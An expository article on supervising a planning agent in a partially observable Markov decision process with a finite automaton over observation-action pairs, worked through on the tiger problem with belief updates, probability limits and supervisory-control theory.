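# Supervising a partially observable planning agent with an automaton over observation-action pairs

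## The agent, its history and the limits placed on it

A planning agent chooses actions by predicting their likely results, often without seeing the full state of its world. For example, a robot's sensors are noisy, and a driver-assistance system cannot directly observe what the driver intends. Such an agent plans from its record of past observations and actions. Anyone trying to keep the agent within limits using only this record knows no more about the hidden state than the agent does.

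Zhang, Wu and Lin (2017), in *Supervisor Synthesis of POMDP based on Automata Learning*, proposed supervising the agent with a finite automaton that follows its observations and actions and determines, after each step, which actions it may take next. A journal version, Wu, Zhang and Lin's *Supervisor synthesis of POMDP via automata learning*, followed in 2021. The proposal builds on an older model, the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing POMDP Policies*, still describe it as the standard framework for decisions under uncertainty.

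### A world the agent cannot fully see

A POMDP consists of:

- a finite set S of states, one of which is the initial state;
- a finite set A of actions;
- a transition function T, where T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′;
- a finite set Z of observations;
- an observation function O, where O(s, z) is the probability of observing z in state s.

"Markov" means the next state depends only on the current state and the action. If every observation reveals the state exactly, the model is an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP).

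The running example is a variant of the tiger problem from *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*, by Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman, who adapted it from a classic puzzle. An agent stands in front of two closed doors. A tiger is behind either the left or the right door, each with probability 1/2. The agent may listen, open the left door or open the right door. Each time it listens, it hears the tiger on one side, and this report is right with probability 0.85. The reports are independent given the tiger's location.

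In the original problem, as Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) present it in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, the agent receives a reward of 10 for opening the door without the tiger, −100 for opening the other door and −1 each time it listens. After the agent opens a door, the problem restarts with the tiger behind a randomly chosen door. The variant here ends when the agent opens a door, and it replaces the rewards with a limit of 0.1 on the probability that the agent meets the tiger within its first 3 actions.

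As a POMDP, this has five states: start, tiger-left, tiger-right, met and safe. The start state is needed because Zhang and colleagues assume that the initial state is known and has its own observation. Where the true starting point is uncertain, they add a dummy initial state whose outgoing transitions carry the initial probabilities. Listening in the start state therefore leads to tiger-left or tiger-right with probability 1/2 each, and opening a door there leads to met or safe with probability 1/2 each. The four observations are start, hear-left, hear-right and ended. The agent observes "ended" in both met and safe, and no later action changes the state.

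A history is the sequence of observations and actions up to now, ending in the latest observation. One history in the example is start, listen, hear-left, listen, hear-left. It does not include the hidden states. The agent could have had this history with the tiger behind either door, though one door is much more likely.

### From history to belief

How much more likely is a matter of Bayes' rule. The agent's belief b is the probability distribution over hidden states, given the history. Suppose the agent holds belief b, takes action a and then observes z. Its new belief in state s′ is

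b′(s′) = O(s′, z) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(z | a, b)

The sum is the probability of landing in s′ before the observation comes in. The factor O(s′, z) weights that by how well s′ accounts for the observation, and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1. (Kaelbling and colleagues let the observation depend on the action as well as the state, which changes nothing essential.)

The agent's first listen returns hear-left. Before this observation, each side has probability 0.5. Tiger-left gets weight 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.425 and tiger-right gets 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.075. Dividing both weights by their total, 0.5, gives a belief of 0.85 for the left and 0.15 for the right. The right door is now the better one to open, with a 0.15 risk that the tiger is behind it.

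After a second hear-left, the two reports together have probability 0.85² = 0.7225 if the tiger is on the left and 0.15² = 0.0225 if it is on the right. The risk that the tiger is behind the right-hand door falls to 0.0225/0.745, or about 0.030. If the second report is hear-right instead, the two reports have probability 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275 whichever side the tiger is on, and the agent is back at even odds.

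| Reports so far | Probability of hearing them | Belief in tiger-left | Risk of opening the better door |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| hear-left | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| hear-left, hear-left | 0.3725 | about 0.970 | about 0.030 |
| hear-left, hear-right | 0.1275 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

(The probabilities in the second column assume an agent that keeps listening. The rows for a first report of hear-right are mirror images.)

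The agent's belief is a sufficient statistic for its history. As Kaelbling and colleagues explain, once the agent has computed its belief correctly, further detail about past actions and observations would give it no more information about the current state. After two conflicting reports, the agent has the same belief about the tiger's position as it had before any reports, but two of its three actions are no longer available.

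### Policies, with and without memory or chance

A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability distribution over actions, for every history. It is deterministic, or "pure", if it always gives a single action, and randomised otherwise. Some researchers, including Zhang and colleagues, call a policy an "adversary", which can mislead because there need not be an opponent.

In the tiger problem, an agent that acts three times has a decision to make at seven histories: one at the start, two after one report and four after two. It chooses among three actions at each, so even this small problem has 3⁷ = 2,187 deterministic policies, though many of them differ only at histories they never reach.

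Letting the action depend on the latest observation alone would be simpler, but the only deterministic policy of this kind within the tiger limit is to listen forever. Without memory, the agent cannot tell a first hear-left from a second, so if it ever opens the right door on hear-left, it does so the first time it hears the tiger on the left. Suppose it opens the right door whenever it hears the tiger on the left and listens again whenever it hears it on the right. It meets the tiger on its second action with probability 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075, and on its third with probability 0.5 × 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.06375. The total, about 0.139, is over the limit. Opening the better door after either report gives 0.15, and all the other ways of opening a door are worse.

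Kaelbling and colleagues note that a memoryless agent can do somewhat better by randomising, as the example shows. Suppose the agent listens first and then, after each report, opens the better-looking door with probability 0.4 and otherwise listens again. Within three actions it opens a door with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.64. The report it acts on is wrong 15 per cent of the time, so its risk is 0.096, just inside the limit. An agent with memory can instead listen twice and open a door only if the reports agree. Without randomising, it opens a door in 74.5 per cent of runs at a total risk of 0.0225, less than a quarter of the memoryless agent's risk.

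Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2010) proved in *Randomness for Free* that deterministic policies in POMDPs are as powerful as randomised ones, provided the policy may use the whole history. For limits with a fixed number of steps, this is because a randomised policy is equivalent to a random choice among deterministic policies. Its risk is the weighted average of theirs, so it lies between the lowest and the highest. For example, an agent that opens a door at once with probability 0.2, and otherwise only listens, has risk 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.1. Anyone looking for the safest or the most dangerous policy can therefore ignore randomised ones, as Zhang and colleagues do. The result does not extend to games against an opponent. Chatterjee and colleagues give a game in which a player with a partial view cannot win with any deterministic strategy, but wins with probability 1 by choosing its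 moves at random.

### A limit on the probability of a bad event

Most planning research is about finding the policy with the highest expected reward. A large penalty for the bad event usually makes such a policy careful, but how careful depends on the other rewards, and a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty. In the original tiger problem, after one report, opening the better door has expected reward 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. An agent with one decision left therefore listens instead, which has a reward of −1. If the penalty is cut from 100 to 10, the expected reward of opening the door rises to 7, so the same agent opens it and accepts a 15 per cent chance of meeting the tiger.

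A probability limit is a cap: the bad event may happen within k steps with probability at most p. To state such limits exactly, Zhang and colleagues use Probabilistic Computation Tree Logic (PCTL), a formal language for requirements on systems that involve chance. The operator they need is "bounded until", written φ₁ U^≤k φ₂. It is true of a run if φ₂ holds in some state within the first k steps and φ₁ holds in every state before that one. The limit then takes the form

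P≤p [ φ₁ U^≤k φ₂ ]

In the tiger example, φ₂ is "the agent has met the tiger". The earlier states need no condition, so φ₁ is "true" and the limit is P≤0.1 [ true U^≤3 met ]. A stricter φ₁ restricts which bad events count. If φ₁ is "the robot has not yet docked" and φ₂ is "the robot has collided", the limit covers only collisions before docking.

According to *The P operator*, a page in the manual for PRISM, a widely used program that checks such formulas, the bound has to hold for all policies, including the worst ones. (PRISM abbreviates the tiger limit to P<=0.1 [ F<=3 met ], with F for "eventually".) The formula is therefore false for an unsupervised tiger agent. Its probability of meeting the tiger within three actions ranges from 0, if it only listens, to 0.85, if it listens once and then opens the door the noise came from. The supervisor must remove enough actions that the highest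 probability among the remaining policies is at most 0.1.

"All policies" here means all policies that depend only on the history. An agent that could see through the doors could choose to meet the tiger with probability 1. Including such an agent in the check would make every supervisor look more dangerous than it is, so Zhang and colleagues restrict the check to policies based on observations.

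The bound k on the number of steps also makes the problem decidable. Without it, as Chakraborty and colleagues recall, no algorithm can decide in general whether a POMDP has a policy that avoids the bad states with more than a given probability.

### Why supervise a planner at all

A supervised planner may do much better than a single policy computed to respect the limit, because the limit doesn't cover most of what makes a policy good. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, study shields, which are runtime filters that block or replace an agent's unsafe actions. They stress that a shield does not depend on the policy the agent follows, so an engineer can retrain or replace the planner and keep the same shield. *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (2015) has a similar aim, which is to allow as many actions as possible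 while ensuring that any way of choosing among them satisfies the requirement. Either way, the assurance is relative to the model, so if the tiger model's 0.85 is wrong, a supervisor built on it inherits the error.

### Finite automata and regular languages

A rule for supervising an agent has to cover every history the agent might encounter, and the number of possible histories doubles at each step even if the agent only listens. A finite automaton makes this manageable by sorting all histories into a fixed number of classes.

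In automata theory, an alphabet is a finite set of symbols, called letters, a string is a finite sequence of letters, and a language is any set of strings. A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) has a finite set of states Q, an alphabet Σ, a transition function δ, an initial state, and a set of accepting states. It is deterministic because δ gives exactly one next state for each state and letter. The DFA starts in the initial state, reads a string one letter at a time, and changes state according to δ. It accepts the string if it is in an accepting state after the last letter. The states in Q belong to the automaton and do not represent the tiger's location.

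For example, suppose an automaton reads the letters L and R, for hear-left and hear-right, and has two states, even and odd. It starts in even, which is also its only accepting state. R switches it to the other state, and L leaves it where it is. On the string RLR it moves to odd, stays there and returns to even, so it accepts. On RL it ends in odd and rejects. It accepts exactly the strings with an even number of R's, and its only memory is its current state, however long the string is.

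A language is regular if some finite automaton accepts exactly the strings in it. The strings with an even number of R's form a regular language. The strings with as many L's as R's do not, because an automaton would have to track how far one letter is ahead of the other, and that lead can grow beyond what a finite set of states can record. Every finite language is regular, since an automaton can have a separate path for each string. A limit over three actions involves only finitely many histories, so it is always regular.

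The number of states an automaton needs still depends on the problem. Kaelbling and colleagues found that the best policy for the original tiger problem, with its rewards and no fixed end, fits into a graph of five nodes. The agent listens until one side has two more reports of the tiger than the other, then opens the door with fewer reports. When they lowered the reliability of the reports from 0.85 to 0.65, the required lead rose from two to five and the graph grew with it. They add that nobody knows how to bound the size of the best such graph from the size of the problem.

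## How the automaton reads a history and limits the next action

A supervisor automaton is a DFA that reads pairs of an observation and the action the agent took in response. It accepts a string of pairs if the supervisor allows the agent to produce that string. Zhang and colleagues call it a za-DFA, after the symbols z for an observation and a for an action. The definition comes from Zhang, Wu and Lin's earlier conference paper, *Learning based supervisor synthesis of pomdp for pctl specifications* (2015). In that paper the supervisor had to select a single action after each history, while in the 2017 version it can allow several.

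### The parts of the automaton

A supervisor automaton is a DFA with start state q₀. Its alphabet Σ contains every pair ⟨z, a⟩ of an observation z and an action a from the POMDP. When the automaton reads ⟨z, a⟩ in state q, it moves to state δ(q, ⟨z, a⟩).

The tiger problem has four observations and three actions, so its alphabet has 12 letters. The letter ⟨hear-left, open-right⟩ stands for hearing the tiger on the left and then opening the right door.

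A history ends in an observation, so its last letter always lacks an action. In the history (start, listen, hear-left, listen, hear-left), the first four entries make two complete letters, ⟨start, listen⟩ and ⟨hear-left, listen⟩, and the final hear-left begins a third. Each of the three actions would complete that letter and produce a different string. The supervisor allows exactly those actions for which the automaton accepts the completed string.

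The automaton's letters include actions because the planner has a choice, and the supervisor must keep track of what it chose. For example, a robot that may either turn or drive on can get the same sensor reading in both cases, but what it may safely do next depends on which it did. A controller that dictates every action can use observations alone, since its own rule fixes what the agent did. In the finite-state controllers that Chakraborty and colleagues study, the current node and the latest observation determine both the action and the next node.

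### One cycle of supervision

At each step, the following happens:

1. The world, in its current hidden state, produces an observation z.
2. With the automaton in state q, the supervisor looks up δ(q, ⟨z, a⟩) for every action a. It allows the actions for which this is an accepting state.
3. The planner picks one of the allowed actions.
4. The automaton moves to δ(q, ⟨z, a⟩), the agent carries out the action, and the world moves to its next hidden state.

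The automaton stays in q until the planner picks an action, because the letter is incomplete without one. The planner may pick an action that is unavailable in the current hidden state. Zhang and colleagues assume that the system then ignores the command and stays in that state.

The two-report supervisor for the tiger problem lets the agent open a door only after two reports agree that the tiger is behind the other door. It needs six states, including a rejecting state, written ×. The table gives the next state for each action.

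| State | Latest observation | listen | open-left | open-right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q₀ (nothing read yet) | start | q₁ | × | × |
| q₁ (one action, no report read) | hear-left | qL | × | × |
| q₁ | hear-right | qR | × | × |
| qL (has read one hear-left) | hear-left | qD | × | qD |
| qL | hear-right | qD | × | × |
| qR (has read one hear-right) | hear-left | qD | × | × |
| qR | hear-right | qD | qD | × |
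| qD (three actions taken) | any | qD | × | × |

All letters missing from the table, such as ⟨ended, listen⟩ in q₁, lead to × as well, but they cannot occur at that point.

Suppose the agent hears the tiger on the left twice. At the start, only ⟨start, listen⟩ leads to an accepting state, so the agent has to listen, and the automaton moves to q₁. After the first hear-left, the agent can again only listen, and the automaton moves to qL. After the second hear-left, the planner can choose either to listen or to open the right-hand door. If the second report is hear-right instead, the agent can only listen.

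The limit in the example covers three actions, so the supervisor could allow any action from qD onwards. The table allows only listening there, so the risk stops growing after the third action. The sensor's reliability of 0.85 is used to design the table, but the supervisor uses no probabilities while it runs and makes three look-ups per step.

### Why rejection is final

Suppose a supervised run has produced the string ⟨z₀, a₀⟩⟨z₁, a₁⟩⟨z₂, a₂⟩. The agent could take a₀ only because the automaton accepts ⟨z₀, a₀⟩, a₁ only because it accepts the first two pairs together, and a₂ only because it accepts all three. A string can therefore occur only if the automaton accepts it and all its initial parts. Zhang and colleagues require the language a supervisor accepts to be prefix-closed, meaning that it contains every initial part of each of its strings.

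So once the automaton rejects a string, nothing that begins with that string can happen. For instance, the automaton rejects ⟨start, open-left⟩, so it doesn't matter how it would classify a longer string that begins the same way. All rejecting states can merge into one sink, such as × in the table, which returns to itself on every letter. Conversely, if every state except the sink is accepting, the language is prefix-closed.

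The smallest supervisor has one accepting state, and every letter leads back to it, so it allows every action. Zhang and colleagues use it when even the most dangerous policy stays within the limit, which in the tiger problem requires a limit of at least 0.85. If even the safest policy exceeds the limit, their procedure returns an automaton that accepts only the empty string, so it does not allow a first action.

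Many reasonable-looking languages are not prefix-closed. The earlier automaton for strings with an even number of R's accepts RR and rejects R. In the tiger problem, someone might describe success by listing the runs in which the agent hears two agreeing reports and opens the other door:

⟨start, listen⟩⟨hear-left, listen⟩⟨hear-left, open-right⟩

and its mirror image. As a description of success this is fine, but as a supervisor it fails at the first step. The string ⟨start, listen⟩ is not on the list, so the supervisor does not allow listening, or anything else, and neither successful run can begin.

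Adding the initial parts solves this but also allows runs that stop short of success, which a supervisor cannot avoid. Ehlers, Lafortune and colleagues (2016), in *Supervisory control and reactive synthesis*, give a minimal example in which a system can perform an event c once or twice and completes a task either way. No supervisor can ensure that the system completes a task only by performing c twice, because it would have to allow the first c, which already completes a task.

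### An allowed action after every observation

Adding the prefixes of the successful runs makes the list of runs prefix-closed, but the list is still a bad supervisor because it has no string in which the second report contradicts the first. This contradiction occurs with probability 0.255 and leaves the agent with no allowed action.

The supervisor can rule out actions but cannot control what the agent observes. It therefore needs to be non-blocking, meaning that after every allowed history and any possible next observation, it must allow at least one action. In symbols, if the automaton accepts w, and z has positive probability after w, then it must accept w⟨z, a⟩ for some action a. Zhang and colleagues require this up to the horizon k. The two-report supervisor meets the condition because it allows listening after conflicting reports.

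Whether a supervisor is non-blocking depends on the POMDP as well as the automaton. In q₁, the two-report supervisor rejects every letter that contains the observation "ended", but this never blocks the agent, because it cannot observe "ended" before opening a door.

Without this condition, the safest supervisor would forbid every action. That would be no use in practice, because a moving car keeps moving even when every command is forbidden. If the agent can choose to do nothing for a step, the model should list doing nothing as an action with its own consequences, and the supervisor should allow it only where those consequences are acceptable.

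Sometimes no action is acceptable after an observation, and the designer has to forbid an earlier action. This happened in Zhang and colleagues' worked example, a POMDP with five hidden states, three actions and two observations, where the probability of failure within three steps was limited to 0.28. One candidate supervisor allowed the action a₁ twice in a row. If the agent then observed z₂, all three actions were acceptable, but if it observed z₁, none were. Since no supervisor can prevent z₁, they forbade the second a₁, whatever the agent had observed before it. Forbidding an action can leave an earlier history with no allowed actions, so their procedure repeats this step until nothing changes.

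### Supervisory control of event systems

The idea of a supervisor that disables some options and leaves the rest to the system comes from control engineering. Ramadge and Wonham surveyed the theory in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (1989). They describe a system such as a factory or a communication network, which they call the plant, by the set L of event sequences it can produce. The supervisor can disable controllable events, such as a machine taking its next workpiece, but not uncontrollable ones, such as the machine breaking down. Wonham, Cai and Rudie (2018) explain in *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems* that it is called a supervisor because it only prevents things from happening, whereas a conventional controller forces them to happen.

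Let K be a non-empty subset of L, containing the sequences that should remain possible. Ramadge and Wonham state that some supervisor achieves exactly K if and only if K is prefix-closed and controllable. For a prefix-closed K, controllable means that

KΣᵤ ∩ L ⊆ K

where Σᵤ is the set of uncontrollable events and KΣᵤ contains every sequence in K followed by one such event. In words, no uncontrollable event can take the plant out of K.

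A supervisor automaton fits into Ramadge and Wonham's theory if each pair ⟨z, a⟩ is split into two events, an uncontrollable observation z followed by a controllable action a. Let K contain all accepted strings, written this way, and all their prefixes. If a sequence in K ends in an action and z can follow, controllability requires the sequence extended by z to be in K too. The extended sequence is in K only if some accepted string continues it, which means that the supervisor allows some action after z. Controllability is therefore the same property that Zhang and colleagues call non-blocking.

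Ramadge and Wonham use "nonblocking" differently. They mark the plant states that represent a completed task, and call a system nonblocking if every sequence it produces can be continued to a completed task. As Ehlers and colleagues point out, this excludes both deadlock, where an unfinished system stops, and livelock, where it keeps running but can never finish.

Suppose opening a door counts as completing the task. After two conflicting reports, the two-report supervisor allows the agent only to listen for the rest of the run. The agent always has an allowed action, so the supervisor is non-blocking as Zhang and colleagues use the word. But the agent can never open a door, so the supervised system is blocking in Ramadge and Wonham's sense. The supervisor automaton's accepting states cannot express Ramadge and Wonham's requirement, because they already show which actions the supervisor allows.

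When a supervisor sees only some of the events, K must also be observable, meaning that the supervisor never has to allow an event after one sequence and forbid it after another that looks the same to it. Dai and Lin define this formally in *A Learning-based Synthesis Approach to Decentralized Supervisory Control of Discrete Event Systems*, where P(s) is what the supervisor sees of a sequence s. A prefix-closed K is observable if, for all s and t in K with P(s) = P(t) and every event σ that the plant can produce after t, sσ ∈ K implies tσ ∈ K.

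The rule "open the right-hand door only if the tiger is on the left" fails this test. When the agent hears the tiger on the left, the rule allows open-right if the tiger is there but forbids it if the agent misheard and the tiger is on the right. The supervisor cannot tell these two runs apart, so it cannot enforce the rule.

This problem cannot arise with a supervisor automaton. Its letters contain only observations and actions, and the supervisor sees both, so two runs that look alike to it are the same string. However, the alphabet cannot express rules about the hidden state. Such rules enter only through the probability limit, which the designer checks against the POMDP beforehand.

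Wonham and colleagues explain that the union of two controllable languages is always controllable, so there is a largest one, but the union of two observable languages may not be observable. Building observability into the alphabet therefore guarantees a single most permissive supervisor when the requirement is a list of forbidden strings. A probability limit applies to all allowed strings together, so it is not a requirement of this kind.

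### Why a finite automaton is enough, and how large it gets

For limits with a fixed horizon k, Zhang and colleagues prove that a supervisor automaton can represent any set of deterministic policies. They list, as a string, each history that a policy in the set can produce within the horizon, followed by the action that policy gives. No string has more than k letters, so the list is finite and therefore regular. Joining the paths for these strings at the start gives a nondeterministic automaton, in which one letter may lead to several states. The standard subset construction turns this into a DFA that accepts exactly the listed strings, by treating each set of states the automaton could be in as a single state.

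The proof covers only the strings, not the policies that produced them. The automaton may also allow other policies, because a planner can follow one policy after some histories and another after others (history mixing). The mixture may violate a limit that each policy satisfies on its own.

The number of strings can grow exponentially with the horizon, roughly as |Σ|ᵏ. With 12 letters and a horizon of three actions, there are 1 + 12 + 144 + 1,728 = 1,885 strings, including the empty one. Only 58 of these can occur in the tiger problem, because every run begins with the observation "start" and only "ended" can follow the opening of a door. The two-report supervisor accepts 10 of the 58, using five accepting states. Four would be enough, because the agent never observes "start" twice and q₀ and q₁ could therefore be merged.

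The number of states an automaton needs depends on how much of the history its rule uses. Suppose the agent may act 20 times. An automaton that distinguishes every sequence of reports needs 2¹⁹ − 1 = 524,287 states to cover the period while the agent is still listening. But the agent's belief depends only on how many more reports favor one side than the other. If the supervisor's rule uses only this lead and the number of actions so far, 190 states are enough.

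*Learning Explainable and Better Performing Representations of POMDP Strategies* (Bork, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) also uses automata instead of tables to represent the memory a policy needs. Even a simple plan may need many states if it involves counting. In one of the paper's tests, a robot that cannot tell the cells of a hallway apart has to go right 50 times and then down. The controller for this task has 53 nodes, mostly to count the steps.

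Zhang and colleagues consider their exponential bound conservative and expect the automata to stay small in practice, but there is little evidence for this so far. Chakraborty and colleagues note that the method has been illustrated on a single hand-made example, the five-state POMDP with a horizon of three, and that they know of no available implementation. They also warn that the search for a permissive policy involves an exponential blow-up in the action space.

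Without a horizon, the list of strings may be infinite and the proof no longer works. Chakraborty and colleagues prove a narrower result for single policies: if some policy avoids the bad states forever with probability greater than α, then so does some policy with finite memory. The proof relies on the beliefs from which the agent can stay safe with certainty. With probability 1, any run that stays safe forever eventually reaches such a belief. The probability of reaching one within d steps rises towards its final value as d grows, so it exceeds α for some finite d. The new policy copies the old one for up to d steps. If it reaches one of these beliefs in that time, it switches to a finite-memory policy that keeps the agent safe. Otherwise, it may do anything afterwards. The proof gives no bound on d, and no algorithm can compute one in general, because a bound would reduce the undecidable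 problem to a finite search.

### Combining the automaton with the POMDP

To check a supervisor against a limit, the designer has to follow the world and the automaton together. Zhang and colleagues combine them into a product, which is an ordinary MDP. Each of its states is a triple (s, z, q): the hidden state s, the observation z that it has just produced, and the state q of the automaton before it reads z. An action a is available in (s, z, q) if q′ = δ(q, ⟨z, a⟩) is an accepting state. It then leads to (s′, z′, q′) with probability

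T(s, a, s′) · O(s′, z′)

Whether the bad event has happened depends only on s, so the limit carries over unchanged.

In the example, the product starts in (start, start, q₀), where the agent can only listen. Listening leads to (tiger-left, hear-left, q₁) with probability 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.425 and to (tiger-left, hear-right, q₁) with probability 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075. When the tiger is on the right, the probabilities are 0.425 for hear-right and 0.075 for hear-left. The agent can reach 19 product states: one at the start, four after the first action, eight after the second and six from the third on. Each has at least one available action, so the supervisor is non-blocking.

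The agent can meet the tiger only by opening the right-hand door in (tiger-right, hear-left, qL) or the left-hand door in (tiger-left, hear-right, qR). It reaches each state with probability 0.5 × 0.15² = 0.01125. Under this supervisor, the risk is therefore at most 0.0225 for any planner, well below the limit of 0.1.

If a supervisor allows only one action after each history, the product is a Markov chain. Chakraborty and colleagues note that a program can check it in time polynomial in the sizes of the POMDP and the controller. If the supervisor leaves a choice, the designer needs the highest risk over all the policies the planner might follow. The usual algorithms for MDPs also run in polynomial time, but they let the action depend on the triple, including the hidden state s. The planner cannot see s, so it has to act the same way in all product states that share a history.

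This makes no difference for the two-report supervisor, because a planner that always opens the allowed door already reaches the maximum risk. It does matter for a looser supervisor that makes the agent listen first and, after each report, allows it to listen again or open the door opposite the latest report. A policy based on the history has a risk of at most 0.15 within three actions. A policy that can see where the tiger is can wait for a wrong report and then open a door, which raises the risk to 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.2775. If the limit were 0.2, the usual check would reject this supervisor even though no planner limited to the history could exceed it.

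Zhang and colleagues therefore check only policies based on observations, although this generally takes time exponential in k. A designer can still try the faster check first, because its answer is never too low. If a supervisor passes it, even a planner that could see the hidden state would stay within the limit.

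## What is guaranteed when the supervisor dictates one action and when it leaves a choice

If the supervisor allows only one action after each history, the designer can state the agent's exact probabilities of failure and success before it runs. When the supervisor leaves a choice, the designer can only give a range for each probability, and the actual values depend on which actions the planner chooses.

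### One number or a range

The two-report supervisor is permissive, because after two agreeing reports the planner may open a door or keep listening. A single-action version would make the planner open the door at that point.

In the single-action version, each of the 19 product states has exactly one available action, so the product is a Markov chain. The agent opens the safe door with probability 0.7225 and the tiger's door with probability 0.0225. In the remaining runs, the reports conflict and the agent opens no door.

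In the permissive version, the planner has a real choice after only two histories, the ones with two agreeing reports. That makes four deterministic planners:

| The planner opens a door after | Failure | Success |
|---|---|---|
| neither history | 0 | 0 |
| two hear-lefts only | 0.01125 | 0.36125 |
| two hear-rights only | 0.01125 | 0.36125 |
| both histories | 0.0225 | 0.7225 |

Randomised planners fall in between. The designer can therefore guarantee that the agent meets the tiger with probability at most 0.0225, whatever the planner. The designer can guarantee only an upper bound on the probability of success, 0.7225, because a planner that never stops listening never succeeds.

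A supervisor guarantees "failure at most p" if the highest failure probability among the planners it allows is at most p, and "success at least r" if the lowest success probability among them is at least r. With a single-action supervisor, the highest and lowest values are the same, so one calculation is enough to check both guarantees. Allowing more actions can widen the range but never narrow it, so a single-action supervisor that always picks from the actions a permissive one allows also meets the permissive one's limit on failure. Under a probability limit, there is generally no single largest set of actions to allow.

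In the five-state example by Zhang and colleagues, the probability of failure within three steps ranges from 0 to 0.96 without supervision, depending on the policy. Their finished supervisor lowers the maximum to 0.271, just under the limit of 0.28, and still allows the policy that never fails. The maximum is therefore a poor guide to how well a planner that tries to avoid failure would do.

A permissive supervisor can guarantee a minimum probability of success if it limits how long the planner may delay. Suppose the agent can take four actions. After two agreeing reports, the supervisor lets it either open the indicated door or listen once more and then open that same door, regardless of the extra report. The planner chooses only when to open the door, so every planner succeeds with probability 0.7225 and fails with probability 0.0225 within the four actions, just as if it had no choice.

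### A counter with no time limit

Suppose the agent may listen any number of times, and the limit applies to meeting the tiger at any time. The supervisor keeps a count that starts at 0, rises by one with each hear-left and falls by one with each hear-right. It caps the count at +2 and −2 to keep it finite. At +2 the supervisor allows the agent to open the right-hand door, and at −2 the left-hand door. This requires an automaton with five accepting states and the sink.

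If the supervisor forces the agent to open the door as soon as the count reaches either end, the result is again exact. Each pair of reports agrees with probability 0.745, in which case the agent opens a door. Otherwise the count returns to 0 and the next pair begins. Two agreeing reports are wrong with probability about 0.030, so the agent succeeds with probability about 0.970. It listens 2.7 times on average.

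Letting the agent keep listening at either end allows a hostile planner to meet the tiger almost every time, even though more evidence would seem only to make the agent safer.

Suppose the tiger is on the left. The true lead of hear-left over hear-right grows by 0.7 per report on average, so after a few dozen reports the planner assigns nearly all probability to the tiger being on the left. The supervisor's count, however, is capped at +2. Whenever the true lead drops four below its highest value so far, for example from 100 to 96, the count reaches −2 and the supervisor allows the agent to open the left-hand door. The planner's belief, based on the full record, still places the tiger on the left, and the planner opens the door.

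Four wrong reports in a row are enough for this, and any given four reports are all wrong about once in 2,000 times. To find the average wait, let e(c) be the expected number of listens before the count first falls from c to c − 1. At +2, only a wrong report lowers the count, so e(2) = 1/0.15, or about 6.7. Below that, a correct report raises the count and the lost ground has to be made up again, which gives

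e(c) = (1 + 0.85 · e(c + 1)) / 0.15

The values for +1, 0 and −1 are about 44, 259 and 1,472, so the planner waits about 1,780 listens on average for the count to go from +2 to −2. Because the count eventually gets there with probability 1, the planner can make its probability of failure arbitrarily close to 1. That probability falls short of 1 only by the small chance that the planner's long record is misleading.

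Short tests would not reveal this, because no planner can fail with probability above 0.04 within the first 20 actions. A hostile planner's failure probability can exceed 0.1 within 250 actions and 0.4 within 1,000.

The repair needs no additional states. When the count first reaches +2 or −2, the supervisor stops counting and from then on allows the agent only to listen or to open the door that the count indicated at that moment. The agent can meet the tiger only if the count reached the wrong end first, which has probability 0.030. The planner's later choices cannot change this probability.

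| When the count reaches +2 or −2, the supervisor | Failure | Success |
|---|---|---|
| makes the agent open the door | 0.030 | 0.970 |
| allows opening or listening, and goes on counting | from 0 to almost 1 | from 0 to almost 1 |
| allows opening or listening, and fixes the door | from 0 to 0.030 | from 0 to 0.970 |

A careful planner benefits from the choice in the last row because it can listen until it is sure and then decline to open the door if the supervisor has chosen the wrong door. It succeeds with probability close to 0.970 and almost never fails, while an agent that has to open the door at once fails in 3 per cent of runs.

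### Planners that know more than the history

All these figures apply to a planner that knows only the history. *Permissive Finite-State Controllers of POMDPs using Parameter Synthesis* (Junges, Jansen and colleagues, 2017) calls such a planner's policy observation-based.

If a designer extends the two-report supervisor to also let the agent open either door as its first action, a planner that knows only the history can fail with probability 0.5 by opening a door at random. A planner with one private report that is right 85 per cent of the time can fail with probability 0.85, and one that knows where the tiger is can fail with probability 1. This extra information could come from a sensor that the designer left out of the model or from another agent's message.

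Like the two-report supervisor, the counter that fixes the door gives the planner no choice until the reports have determined which door it may open. Private knowledge therefore makes no difference under either supervisor, and the counter's limit of 0.030 holds even for a planner that can see the tiger.

In other cases the difference is small. Suppose the counter is never clipped, which would need infinitely many states, so the agent may open a door only while the true lead is at least two. Whenever a planner without private knowledge opens a door, its risk is at most 0.030. A planner that can see the tiger would open a door only if the lead reached two on the wrong side. The probability that this ever happens is (0.15/0.85)², or about 0.031.

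To cover such planners, a designer can run the ordinary MDP check on the product, which lets the action depend on the hidden state. This only covers knowledge of what the model already includes in its state. In the five-state tiger model, the tiger has no location until the agent has left the start state. If the supervisor allows either door as the first action, the check would give a worst case of 0.5, although a planner that has looked behind the doors can reach 1. The designer would have to split the start state into two, one for each location of the tiger.

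### What the checks cost within a fixed number of steps

For a single-action supervisor, a computer has to solve one system of linear equations with one unknown per state of the Markov chain. This takes time polynomial in the number of states of the POMDP and the automaton.

The automaton may be very large, though, because a rule with a short description, such as a small program that reads the whole history, may distinguish exponentially many histories and need as many states. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* covers policies with short descriptions in POMDPs that run for a finite number of steps. Calculating the expected reward of such a policy is complete for PP, a complexity class between NP and PSPACE, so a polynomial-time method is unlikely to exist.

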